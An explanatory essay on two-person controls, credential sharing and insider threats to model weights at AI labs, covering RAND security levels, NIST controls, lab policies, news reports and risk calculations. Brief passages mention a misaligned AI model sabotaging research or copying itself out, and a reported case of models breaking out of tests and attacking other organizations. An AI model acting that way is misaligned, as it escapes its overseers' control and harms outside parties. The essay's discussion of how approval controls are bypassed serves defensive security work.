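# Credential sharing and the circumvention of multi-party controls in AI labs

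## The controls and the ways they fail

Multi-party controls are security rules that stop one person from carrying out a sensitive action alone. Banks, armies and software companies have used them for decades, and frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, now use them to guard those models. Circumventing such a control means carrying out the action without a second person's real agreement. One common way is credential sharing, in which somebody uses another person's password, hardware key, access token or badge, whether or not the owner knows what it is for.

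### What a lab protects

The main asset is the model weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of. During training, the lab saves copies of them, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. A late checkpoint can be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. The lab also has to protect its training code, training data and the jobs running on its computing cluster, where tampering is as much a worry as theft. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who write about borrowing security habits from fields such as nuclear energy, list leaked weights and backdoors (hidden behavior that someone plants in a model) as two near-term risks from a compromised development process.

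A lab cannot revoke stolen weights as it would a stolen password, because the copy is on somebody else's disk. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the thief can run the model on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, by Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies, points out that the thief can also retrain the model for other purposes and publish the result. Size is little obstacle, since a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in 2023, it planned a slow release to researchers and partners. According to Volkov and colleagues, the weights were on the message board 4chan a week later, and a wave of outside development followed.

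### From two keys to two logins

Two-person controls are older than computers. A bank's safe-deposit box opens with two keys. Crews of American Minuteman missiles keep their launch authenticators in a safe with two locks, and each crew member can open only one of them. To launch, they must turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. *Two-Person Integrity* describes similar rules for military cipher keys. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys, the container must have two combination locks, and no one person may ever hold both combinations.

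In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that the principle carries over to computer systems. In 2023 Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for "two-party control" over every system that a lab uses to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, citing bank vaults, medicine, manufacturing and finance as precedents. Under this design nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and gets it only temporarily. Anthropic said that large technology companies already worked this way and that small labs could too. It wanted governments to write the requirement into their purchasing contracts. At the time, Anthropic was still putting the controls in place itself.

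A two-person rule is any requirement that two authorized people take part in an action. When software enforces the rule by blocking a request until someone else approves it, it is usually called multi-party authorization. The person who asks is the requester, and the person who must agree is the approver. Official US texts tend to use the terms interchangeably. For instance, the security control in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* treats approval by two people as the same thing as "two-person control". But the glossary entry *two-person control* from NIST, the US standards agency, requires at least two people to watch over the material continuously, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. An approver who clicks a button and goes back to other work does not meet that definition.

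Separation of duties is a broader practice of dividing a process so that no one person controls all the steps needed to abuse it. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the standard example that the same programmer should not write, test and approve a change. Access logging, the simplest of these controls, records who opened, changed or moved what, and when.

### One request to copy a checkpoint

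Suppose a researcher makes a routine, legitimate request to copy last night's checkpoint from the training cluster to another cluster, where a colleague's team will evaluate it.

When a researcher logs in with a password and a physical security key, the software matches those credentials to an account, but it cannot detect who is using them.

The requester then gives a reason, in this case evaluation of this checkpoint, with a ticket number. A carelessly designed system accepts any text. In a book chapter on restricting access, engineers at Google recommend a structured justification that software can check against a real ticket and a set of access policies, so that nobody gets in with a made-up number.

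The request then goes to an approver. The approver knows what a yes will permit when the researcher asks to copy one named file to one named place, but learns very little about what will happen next when the researcher asks to join a group that can read all the lab's weights. Google advises using narrow requests where possible and keeps broad ones for unusual work that no existing tool covers.

After the approval, the researcher has access for, say, four hours, and then it expires automatically. The system also logs the access. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces a US government control that suggests recording the event, the time, the source and destination addresses, the user or process, the files, and whether the attempt succeeded.

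This is close to what Anthropic described in May 2025 for its own weights: a physical security key, a justification, a second party's authorization at the time of the request, and permission that expires. Anthropic said that with these controls, compromising any one account is less likely to expose the weights. Google lists other benefits: a second person catches honest mistakes, and a dishonest employee has to consider the risk of being disciplined.

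Separation of duties protects the systems that approve and audit requests. The researcher making a request should not be able to edit the list of approvers. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* gives the general rule that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit.

### Five failures

**One person holds both identities.** The researcher files the request, then logs in as a colleague and approves it. A missile crew member cannot do this because the key slots are too far apart, but one person can use two logins on the same screen. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry standard for preventing software tampering, describes the same method for approving code changes, and a variant in which the second identity is a robot account that an employee controls. Its remedy is to bar robots from reviewing or to require more human reviewers.

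An outsider can get into the same position without anyone sharing credentials. Google notes that requesters and approvers usually work on the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who breaks into one may well break into several. It therefore makes requesters also confirm risky operations on a separate, hardened phone. An attacker might also set up their own approver. Commvault's product manual, *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat*, specifies a 24-hour wait before new approvers can approve anything. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* requires approval for changes to single sign-on, the central login service, because whoever controls that service decides who can log in as an approver.

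**The approver is deceived or does not look.** Here the colleague is real and uses their own login. The ticket may describe an evaluation that nobody has planned, or the screen may show the destination as a string of characters that the colleague can't interpret. The request may change after the approval, so SLSA recommends that software cancel an approval when the thing approved changes. The colleague may also approve out of habit without looking. Google observes that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk. It suggests letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards and having someone independent audit a share of approvals. An edition of the SLSA list that predates the current version 1.2 offered no mitigation for reviewers who are tricked or approve blindly.

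**The two collude.** The requester and approver both know that the copy is illegitimate, but the request still passes every check. A lab can rotate approval duties, as myctrl.tools describes, so that a requester can't count on getting a particular approver. It can also require more approvers or more senior ones, though SLSA warns of diminishing returns. The log is most useful in this case because it correctly names both people involved.

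Anthropic disclosed that, among insiders, its 2025 protections covered only "basic" ones, meaning those without access to systems that process weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, counted as a "sophisticated" insider and was out of scope, including the researcher with the checkpoint request. These definitions come from version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, according to the policy page (Anthropic, 2023).

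**The rule does not cover every route.** For example, approval software may guard the copying tool while the same checkpoint also sits in a backup, or while a service account (an account used by software and not tied to one named person) can read the storage directly. The weights can also leak through another company. In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model from the French lab Mistral leaked. Volkov and colleagues write that reporting suggests Mistral had shared the full model with a few other firms, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Approval steps inside Mistral would not have covered that employee, but the controls Volkov and colleagues propose would have, because they let outsiders work with the weights only in a secure reading room or on locked-down laptops without ports.

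Many of the routes that a control leaves uncovered are deliberate. Commvault's exclusion lists let chosen users skip approval for chosen operations. Emergency access skips approval when the authorization system breaks, so Google restricts it to a small team, in some cases to particular rooms, and monitors every use. Administrators may be able to switch the rule off, so changes to the rule need a second person too. Other routes are omissions. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* cites the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the code pushed a change that redirected funds to themself. A mandatory second reviewer could have caught it. The current SLSA specification calls access settings "almost impossible to get right and keep right", and Anthropic still had "exceptions and bypasses" to reduce in 2025.

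Nobody can list every route, so it helps to have a control that works without knowing the route. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits a second, copying out a 70-billion-parameter model of 140 gigabytes would take about 31 hours, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary, and they do not protect a copy that a partner already has.

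**Investigators can't tell from the log who acted.** When someone checks weeks later who copied a checkpoint, the entry may show a colleague who was on holiday, or an administrator account that six people use. This failure doesn't itself move any files, but it removes much of the deterrent, because fear of discipline only works on people who expect to be identified. It can also put an innocent colleague under suspicion.

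### Borrowed credentials and social engineering

Borrowed credentials lead directly to two of these failures. Someone who uses a colleague's login to approve their own request acts as both requester and approver, and the log wrongly records the colleague as the approver. The log is wrong even when the motive is harmless, such as finishing a job before a deadline. Sharing credentials can also open a route that the control does not cover, for example when a team passes around the key to a service account. People can collude without sharing a login, but a colluding approver may prefer to lend theirs and be elsewhere when it is used. Investigators then cannot tell from the log whether the login's owner was an accomplice or a victim.

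Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or approval. An approver may review a request and be fooled by it, or may give in to a manager. In both cases no credential changes hands, the log is accurate, and a stronger login would not have helped. Approving a request without looking at it is a different failure, because it requires no deception. Social engineering can also be a way to obtain a credential. If a caller posing as technical support persuades an approver to reveal a login code, the caller can approve requests as that person, and the log will show the approver's name.

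## What lab security frameworks require and what labs do

A lab that wants to prevent these failures first has to decide whom it is defending against. The research organization RAND (2024) published a widely used scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop:

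- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or are looking for an easy target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND says its lists are benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not a compliance regime, so a lab that describes itself as "SL3" is relying on its own interpretation of the list.

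An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including employees, contractors and partners' staff. Most of RAND's measures concern outsiders, but its controls on insiders vary considerably between security levels.

### RAND's levels, from the insider's side

RAND's framework bans all password sharing even at SL1, its lowest security level, and requires each user to have their own device and account. Employees must log in with a second factor, which can be as weak as a code sent by text message. A log records which account opened the model weights and when.

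At SL2 the second factor becomes a physical security key, which the user has to present for every sensitive action, or again after a short gap of perhaps 60 seconds. Lending a login for an afternoon is therefore awkward, because the borrower needs the key the whole time. The log now accepts new entries but no edits. The full development team can still have access, and researchers may make untracked copies of the weights as long as the same rules protect each copy.

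RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, while noting that they are "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. Its experts' estimates help explain this choice. They put the chance that an amateur or an opportunistic professional could bribe someone at a given target, or otherwise win their cooperation, at no more than 20%. They put it at 60–80% for a crime syndicate or a leading state group, and above 80% for the most capable states. They rated planting a job candidate as harder for syndicates (at most 20%) and leading state groups (40–60%), but still put the top states above 80%. These figures are rounded averages of opinion, and nobody has measured the real rates. A lab that stops at SL2 has prepared only for attackers who probably can't recruit its staff, and it has done little about employees who act on their own.

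Approval by a second person is first required at SL3. Several people, including a key executive such as the head of information security, must approve each copy of the full weights, for example when a researcher wants to copy a checkpoint to another cluster. The lab sets the number of copies in advance and records each one. No more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this kind of limit.

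Everyone else works through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult, and RAND describes three kinds. Researchers can use services that the security team has checked, which return a model's answers but never its weights. Up to 100 people can run whatever code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 people can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, in a room where security staff keep storage devices from going in or out. RAND admits that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work, don't meet this requirement because they give the user the full weights.

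The output limit is one of the few controls here that would still work if requester and approver were colluding. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher and gives 50 accounts with a quota as an example. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months to copy out a 1-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 20 months. RAND warns that a thief might need only a compressed copy or part of the model, and advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need more than eight years and all 50 would need two months.

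The rest of the access rules at SL3 protect the controls themselves. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement, whether through a "force submit" button, by opening the files with another tool, or through a known bug. Nobody has persistent access, so permissions must be renewed periodically. Security staff also review every sensitive action before it happens, which RAND accepts may cause significant delay. Their review gives some protection against people who approve changes without checking them, though the reviewers can be careless too.

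SL3 also requires an insider threat program. The lab must check the background of every employee, screen those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months, and train staff to recognize and report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of people convicted of taking data from their employers, which found that in almost 40% of the cases, others had noticed worrying behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest. The lab must also tell employees that it monitors what they do with the weights and that it will prosecute tampering, a warning that deters people only if the logs identify them correctly.

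SL4 controls are designed for the possibility that software fails and that two people might collude. Monitoring logs go through one-way hardware links to a separate network, so even an administrator cannot alter them afterwards. Any activity outside a small set of well-understood patterns triggers an alert. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait, for example 24 hours, between proposal and approval. RAND's reason is that an attacker with access to several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The delay also helps against an employee who has borrowed a colleague's login, because the colleague and the rest of the team have time to notice.

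The physical rule at SL4 is stricter than a two-person rule, because even two people together need further approval to reach the machines that hold the weights. Third parties never get access to the weights, which would have ruled out the sharing that reportedly led to the Mistral leak. RAND also wants employees to know where to report suspected illegitimate access, including outside the company (to the FBI, for instance) if a senior official is involved. This could help a junior approver whose boss is involved, which few of the other controls do.

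RAND bases its recommendations for staff with direct access to the weights on the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. These include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests. It acknowledges that nobody knows how well such tests predict misconduct, but recommends them because at least some forms have deterred it.

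Under SL5, even authorized staff can interact with the system only with other trusted, authorized staff present. This is much closer to the old military two-person rule than to having a second person click to approve a request. Several people must approve any transfer of information out of the isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave it in a month. RAND also rules out the usual exceptions to strict rules. If someone loses a key to the weights, the data are lost, because there is no recovery system and nobody to appeal to. Staff may not break a security policy even to restore a service that is down, so the emergency access that Google keeps for a small team would not be allowed.

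RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most controversial measures were those they expected to do the most harm to productivity and office culture, which include many insider controls.

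### Ideas are harder to guard than files

A dishonest researcher may not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion report RAND published in July 2026, covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Software can block access to a file until someone approves the request, but it can't stop a researcher from describing a technique in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of these insights can be written in a few lines of code or picked up from a glance at someone's screen.

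The report adds five levels of its own, ISL1 to ISL5, to the weight levels. Its main tool is compartmentalization, or splitting up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is informal, and managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3 the lab lists the people in each compartment by name, and software enforces the list. Administrators get their powers for a short time and a stated reason, such as a ticket, and lose them automatically. Software models each user's normal behavior and flags departures from it.

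ISL3 also includes threshold cryptography, a form of two-person control that does not depend on anyone's diligence. The lab splits a secret key into shares held by different people or machines, and the key works only when a minimum number of shares, say three out of five, are combined. An administrator cannot switch this off as they might an approval rule, because no single place holds the whole key. One person who collects enough other people's shares can still defeat it, so the shares need the same protection from lending as any other credential.

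From ISL4 upwards, nobody may access the most sensitive insights alone. Staff in powerful roles must also take vacations and rotate their duties, so that someone else does the job and may notice what the usual holder has been doing. Banks have long used this rule against fraud. It can also expose borrowed logins, because an account should not be active while its owner is on a mandatory vacation. At ISL5, the two-person rule applies to every physical transfer of data between compartments, and staff in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to any other.

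Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate each method of attack for each class of attacker. The experts rated attacks through exposed credentials and social engineering as feasible even for amateurs, because they exploit defenders' mistakes and need little skill. This is a reason to fix these basic weaknesses before paying for the shielded rooms of ISL4. The evidence is again expert judgment, from a workshop exercise with 20 participants and eight interviews. The experts mostly agreed on how much the stricter measures would help and cost, but disagreed about whether they were worth it for a given company.

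### From a benchmark to a list of controls

RAND's lists describe roughly what a security team should build, but a requirement that an auditor can check must be more exact. For that, most US organizations would look in Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. Two of its controls set out the general rules, and four more apply dual authorization to particular tasks.

| Control | What it requires |
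|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | The organization identifies duties that it must divide and sets access rights to match |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people approve the commands or actions that the organization lists |
| AU-9(5) | Two people approve moving or deleting audit records |
| CM-5(4) | Two people approve changes to chosen parts of the system |
| CP-9(7) | Two people approve deleting or destroying backups |
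| MP-6(7) | Two people approve wiping storage media |

The last four mostly guard against destruction and tampering. A thief can steal a checkpoint from a backup by reading it, which CP-9(7) does not restrict. A lab therefore has to add "copy model weights", and every other action with the same result, to its own list under AC-3(2). NIST's ready-made packages of controls include separation of duties only at the moderate level and above, and every dual-authorization control is optional. A supplier can therefore meet the high package and still let one administrator act alone.

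NIST is now adapting the catalog for AI through "overlays", which are selections of controls fitted to a particular kind of system. It published a concept paper on AI overlays in August 2025, and in early 2026 it was still collecting comments on an outline for one of them.

A private group has gone further for the top level with *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an overlay for labs that expect to be a priority target for a major state. It contains 43 controls in 10 families and aims for readiness by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and workforce, because those take years to prepare. It also treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Some of the hardest personnel questions are still open, such as what screening is equivalent for staff who are not US citizens, and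 how far a lab can monitor employees in states that restrict monitoring.

The standard comes from a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a working group on personnel security. Its co-leader, Lisa Thiergart, explained in a talk why the group did not simply copy government practice (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She argued that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, that a very high share of their technical staff are not US citizens, and that extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. These objections are reasonable, but they apply to the controls that RAND relies on against planted employees. Thiergart's answer was to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones elsewhere, and the open questions suggest that the new methods are still unfinished.

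### What companies and lawmakers promise

Anthropic has made an unusually precise promise to require a second person's approval, specifying when the approval must come and that the permission expires. It has been just as explicit about whom its 2025 protections did not cover, and on that point it differs from RAND.

RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees, and most of its rules concern people who already have access to the weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, excluded both those people and anyone who could request temporary access. The second group may be larger. Where nobody has standing access, everyone who works with the weights must request temporary access, so the exclusion covers all of them.

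To its credit, Anthropic published the exclusion and uses two-party control anyway, which still helps when an outsider compromises a single account. But the policy's promise to protect against insiders covered colleagues who had no access to the checkpoint, not the researcher with the checkpoint request. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, so a buyer or regulator should check how the current version defines an insider before relying on it.

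California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders, but each company chooses its own controls, and a developer could comply without a two-person rule.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its security chapter, signatories commit to specifying the attackers they are defending against, including insiders, and to running background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Including people who could obtain access covers those whom Anthropic's 2025 definition left out, but a background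 check is a much weaker safeguard than a second approver. It can reveal a past conviction or a false résumé, but it doesn't prevent an honest employee from lending a colleague a login.

### What labs do in practice

Outsiders know little about how closely labs follow any of this. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some still much lower. The estimate was a personal impression from dealing with the companies, and it is now a year and a half old. If it was right, most labs were then just reaching the level at which RAND starts to count insiders as a threat. Thiergart also mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. That would fail SL2, which allows them only on servers, and it would make most approval rules pointless, since researchers don't need anyone's approval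 to get a file they already have.

A more recent assessment, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), is just as critical. It draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, and concludes that AI labs, like governments and large companies, have yet to adopt systematic and lasting security practices. It calls for personnel vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, and ranks methods for auditing AI companies among the ten most important priorities. Several contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to labs and could profit from such audits, as the paper discloses. The case for audits is still strong, because the public currently has to rely on what companies write about themselves and what employees tell reporters.

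The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described two employees who raised an alarm with top executives months before the company's models broke out of their tests and attacked other organizations. According to the newspaper, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The dispute was about containing models, not sharing credentials, but it bears on insider controls because the executives prevailed. At SL4, RAND wants a security team that can veto such decisions even when a product suffers. A reviewer who expects executives to overrule them has less reason to refuse a request.

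A few weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that staff had raised security concerns with company leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. The report followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

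The most specific complaint was about OpenAI's code. Reuters reported that the company kept most of it in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search through that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

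The arrangement these people describe would fall short of ISL2, the level in RAND's scale for insights at which managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. An employee who can already read everything never has to file a request or borrow a login, so no approval rule covers their access, and their reading looks like ordinary work in the log. The sources were anonymous, however, and some of what they described is in the past. One of them agreed with OpenAI that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

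OpenAI disputes the wider picture. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. If so, the complaints are evidence about how OpenAI protects its ideas but say very little about how it protects its weights, and they don't show whether a second person has to approve access to either. Two people familiar with the matter also said the company had changed course. One of them said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure. On November 2, the day before the Reuters story appeared, OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

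Spokesperson Elana Widmann, asked about the employees' view that management had not acted, said that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Widmann said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". Widmann named insiders as a threat, which is more than RAND asks for at SL2, but did not say how many people can reach the weights or whose approval they need first.

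## How much protection a second person adds

How much protection an approval rule provides depends largely on how many people have access and how many must agree. Labs don't publish enough data for outsiders to estimate that protection, but a calculation with invented probabilities can still show which design choices matter most.

### Two people who might both say yes

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access to a model's weights would abuse it with probability p = 1%. A lab that relies on one person's honesty then fails 1 time in 100. If the lab requires a second person, and the two people's honesty is independent, the probability that both would abuse their access is p², or 1 in 10,000, so the rule seems to make the weights 100 times safer.

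Real colleagues are rarely that independent. They may share a grievance, or a manager who pressures them both. The correlation r measures this link and ranges from 0 if there is no connection to 1 if the two always behave alike. When the first person is willing, the second is willing with probability p + r(1 − p), so the pair fails with probability p² + r·p(1 − p). Even at r = 0.1, a willing requester would find a willing approver about 11% of the time instead of 1%. The pair would then fail about 1 time in 920, which is roughly nine times better than one person alone but far from the 1 in 10,000 the lab expected.

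If one person can use both credentials, the figure goes straight back to 1 in 100.

The calculation so far counts only dishonest approvers. An honest approver who signs without checking is just as useful to a thief and probably easier to find. If one approver in five does this, the pair fails at least 1 time in 500, even if nobody colludes.

### Asking around for a login

Suppose 50 people hold access and one of them, who is dishonest, wants to borrow a login from any of the other 49. If each colleague has a 2% chance of lending one, the chance that all 49 refuse is 0.98 multiplied by itself 49 times, or 37%, so the requester succeeds 63% of the time. Even if 98% of a lab's staff would never lend a login, a dishonest employee who kept asking could still obtain one.

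Reporting makes the requester much less likely to succeed. Suppose 30% of those who refuse also tell the security team, and that a report ends the attempt. Each conversation then has a 2% chance of a loan, a 29.4% chance of a report, and a 68.6% chance of a quiet refusal, after which the requester moves on to the next person. The requester gets a loan before being reported only about 6% of the time.

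The lab can also have its software assign one approver to each request and reject approvals from anyone else. Only that approver's login will then work, and the requester has a 2% chance of being able to borrow it.

| Chance that the requester borrows a usable login | 50 holders | 20 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Requester may ask anyone, nobody reports | 63% | 32% |
| Requester may ask anyone, 10% of refusers report | 17% | 15% |
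| Requester may ask anyone, 30% of refusers report | 6% | 6% |
| Software assigns one approver | 2% | 2% |

Cutting the number of credential holders from 50 to 20 halves the risk if nobody reports, but makes almost no difference once 30% do, because the requester gets caught long before asking everyone. Even a 10% reporting rate reduces the risk more than that cut does. A lab that can't easily shrink its research team can therefore still reduce the risk by getting more people to report.

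The model's main weakness is that it treats all colleagues alike. A real requester would start with a close friend, who is more likely to lend a credential and less likely to report the request. The top three rows are therefore probably too optimistic, and the case for assigned approvers is stronger than the table suggests. Assignment works only if the requester can't keep withdrawing and resubmitting the request until a friend is assigned, so the software should limit reassignments and flag repeated ones. People may also hesitate to report a colleague over what sounds like a small favor. A lab will get more reports if filing one takes one click and doesn't accuse anyone.

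The two models can be combined to estimate how often someone gets past the control with a borrowed login. If 1% of requesters are dishonest, this happens about 1 time in 160 when requesters can ask anyone and there is no reporting, and about 1 time in 5,000 when the approver is assigned.

### How many people should hold access

Fewer holders also means fewer potential thieves. If each of 50 people has an independent 1% probability of being someone who would abuse access, there is a 39% chance that the group contains at least one such person and a 9% chance that it contains at least two. With 20 holders, the figures are 18% and 1.7%. Reducing the group from 50 to 20 therefore roughly halves the chance of a lone thief but cuts the chance of a possible conspiracy by a factor of five, so keeping the group small helps a lab more if it already has a two-person rule.

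Some of RAND's experts strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab aggressively cuts the number of people authorized to access them, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or not worthwhile. Neither side had data from labs that had tried both approaches, and the two sides may have had different attackers in mind. If an outsider needs to hijack only one employee's account, each additional person with access is another target, and reporting by honest colleagues doesn't help if the attacker never asks them for anything.

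RAND suggests making the question matter less by having researchers do most of their work through the restricted interfaces it requires at SL3. The lab could then cut the number of people with full access with much less loss of productivity. That seems right, but part of the interface approach is also disputed. RAND's experts had a heated debate about output limits, which some called incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

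The nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that a very small guard force may not have enough people to run a two-person rule. A lab with four approvers has the same problem at night and on holidays, and will be tempted to use emergency access more often.

### One break-in at Bangladesh Bank

Limiting credentials to a few people did not prevent a theft from Bangladesh's central bank. According to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank's inefficiency, neglect led to reserve heist*, eight officials there were responsible for payments over Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. In February 2016, thieves used the bank's own Swift system to try to move nearly $1 billion out of its account in New York, and they got away with $81 million.

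The US Department of Justice described the break-in in a 2018 criminal complaint, which blamed North Korean hackers. The break-in began with emails from a fake job applicant in early 2015, and at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the linked file. By late January 2016, the hackers had moved through the network to the system that handled Swift messages. From there they could impersonate the employees authorized to create and send those messages.

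The public record is less clear about how the hackers got each login. A summary of the Bangladeshi inquiry, reported in BloombergQuint's *Empty Printer Tray Among Missed Cues Cited in Bangladesh Hack*, blamed an engineer for removing antivirus software in November 2015, which probably let the hackers record back-office workers' keystrokes. The inquiry also found that the engineer had copied two officials' Swift user IDs and passwords. TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* (2025) traces the keystroke recording to malware installed on January 19 and 20, and also reports two compromised officials.

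In May 2016, Swift told its customers about two thefts, without naming the victims (Swift, 2016). In both, the attackers had obtained credentials with the authority to "create, approve and submit" messages. Swift did not specify whether a single account had all three powers. Either one did, in which case the bank had no real separation of duties, or the thieves stole credentials for more than one account.

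Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. The common cause here was the network. According to The Daily Star, the inquiry found that a link set up in August 2015 had let any computer on the bank's local network send Swift messages to New York. The bank's later checks depended on the same machines. The Justice Department described malware that interfered with both the confirmations and the database of sent messages, so staff were less likely to notice the theft afterwards.

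Adding approvers does little against such an attack. If one break-in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of capturing every login on a network, then approval on that network fails at least 1 time in 1,000, whether it requires two people or five. The checks that worked in 2016 were at other institutions. TBS Graduates counts 35 fraudulent requests, worth $951 million, of which the New York Fed processed only five, worth $101 million. A misspelled name stopped a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka.

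The equivalent for a lab is to have people approve requests on a device that the first break-in can't reach, such as the hardened phones Google uses. A physical key also helps, because malware that records keystrokes can't copy it.

Nobody has settled whether anyone inside the bank helped. Swift thought the thieves' knowledge of bank procedures could have come from insiders, from hacking or from both. The newspaper Naya Diganta described a draft charge sheet against 64 people, including the bank's former governor. But in November 2026, more than ten years after the theft, bdnews24.com (2026) reported that the investigators' report to the court had been postponed for the hundredth time.

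### When extra guards make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned about this kind of failure in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), long before the theft. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan argued that more guards could backfire for three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length.

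One risk of adding a safeguard is that it may itself destroy the others. An extra engine can keep an airliner flying when the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing weighed these risks for its 777 and chose two engines rather than three or more. A guard can also be the attacker. Speakers at an *Insider threats panel* (2017) used the case of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister whose own guards killed her in 1984, as their first lesson. At a lab, each added approver is another person with some power over the weights.

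People also relax when they think someone else will catch a problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Unlike engines, guards can become less careful because they know they have a backup.

Finally, people who feel protected may take more risks. In 1986 the managers responsible for the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal. They dropped their objections to the launch after an official reminded them that there was a second seal behind it, but the cold affected both seals. A lab would make a similar mistake if it gave another hundred people access because "everything needs approval anyway".

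Sagan is persuasive about what can go wrong, but says much less about how often it does. In his example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied that the result depends heavily on that assumption. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the group's effectiveness never collapses. The figures below show the results under each assumption if one alert guard is enough to stop an attack.

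| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points each time | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

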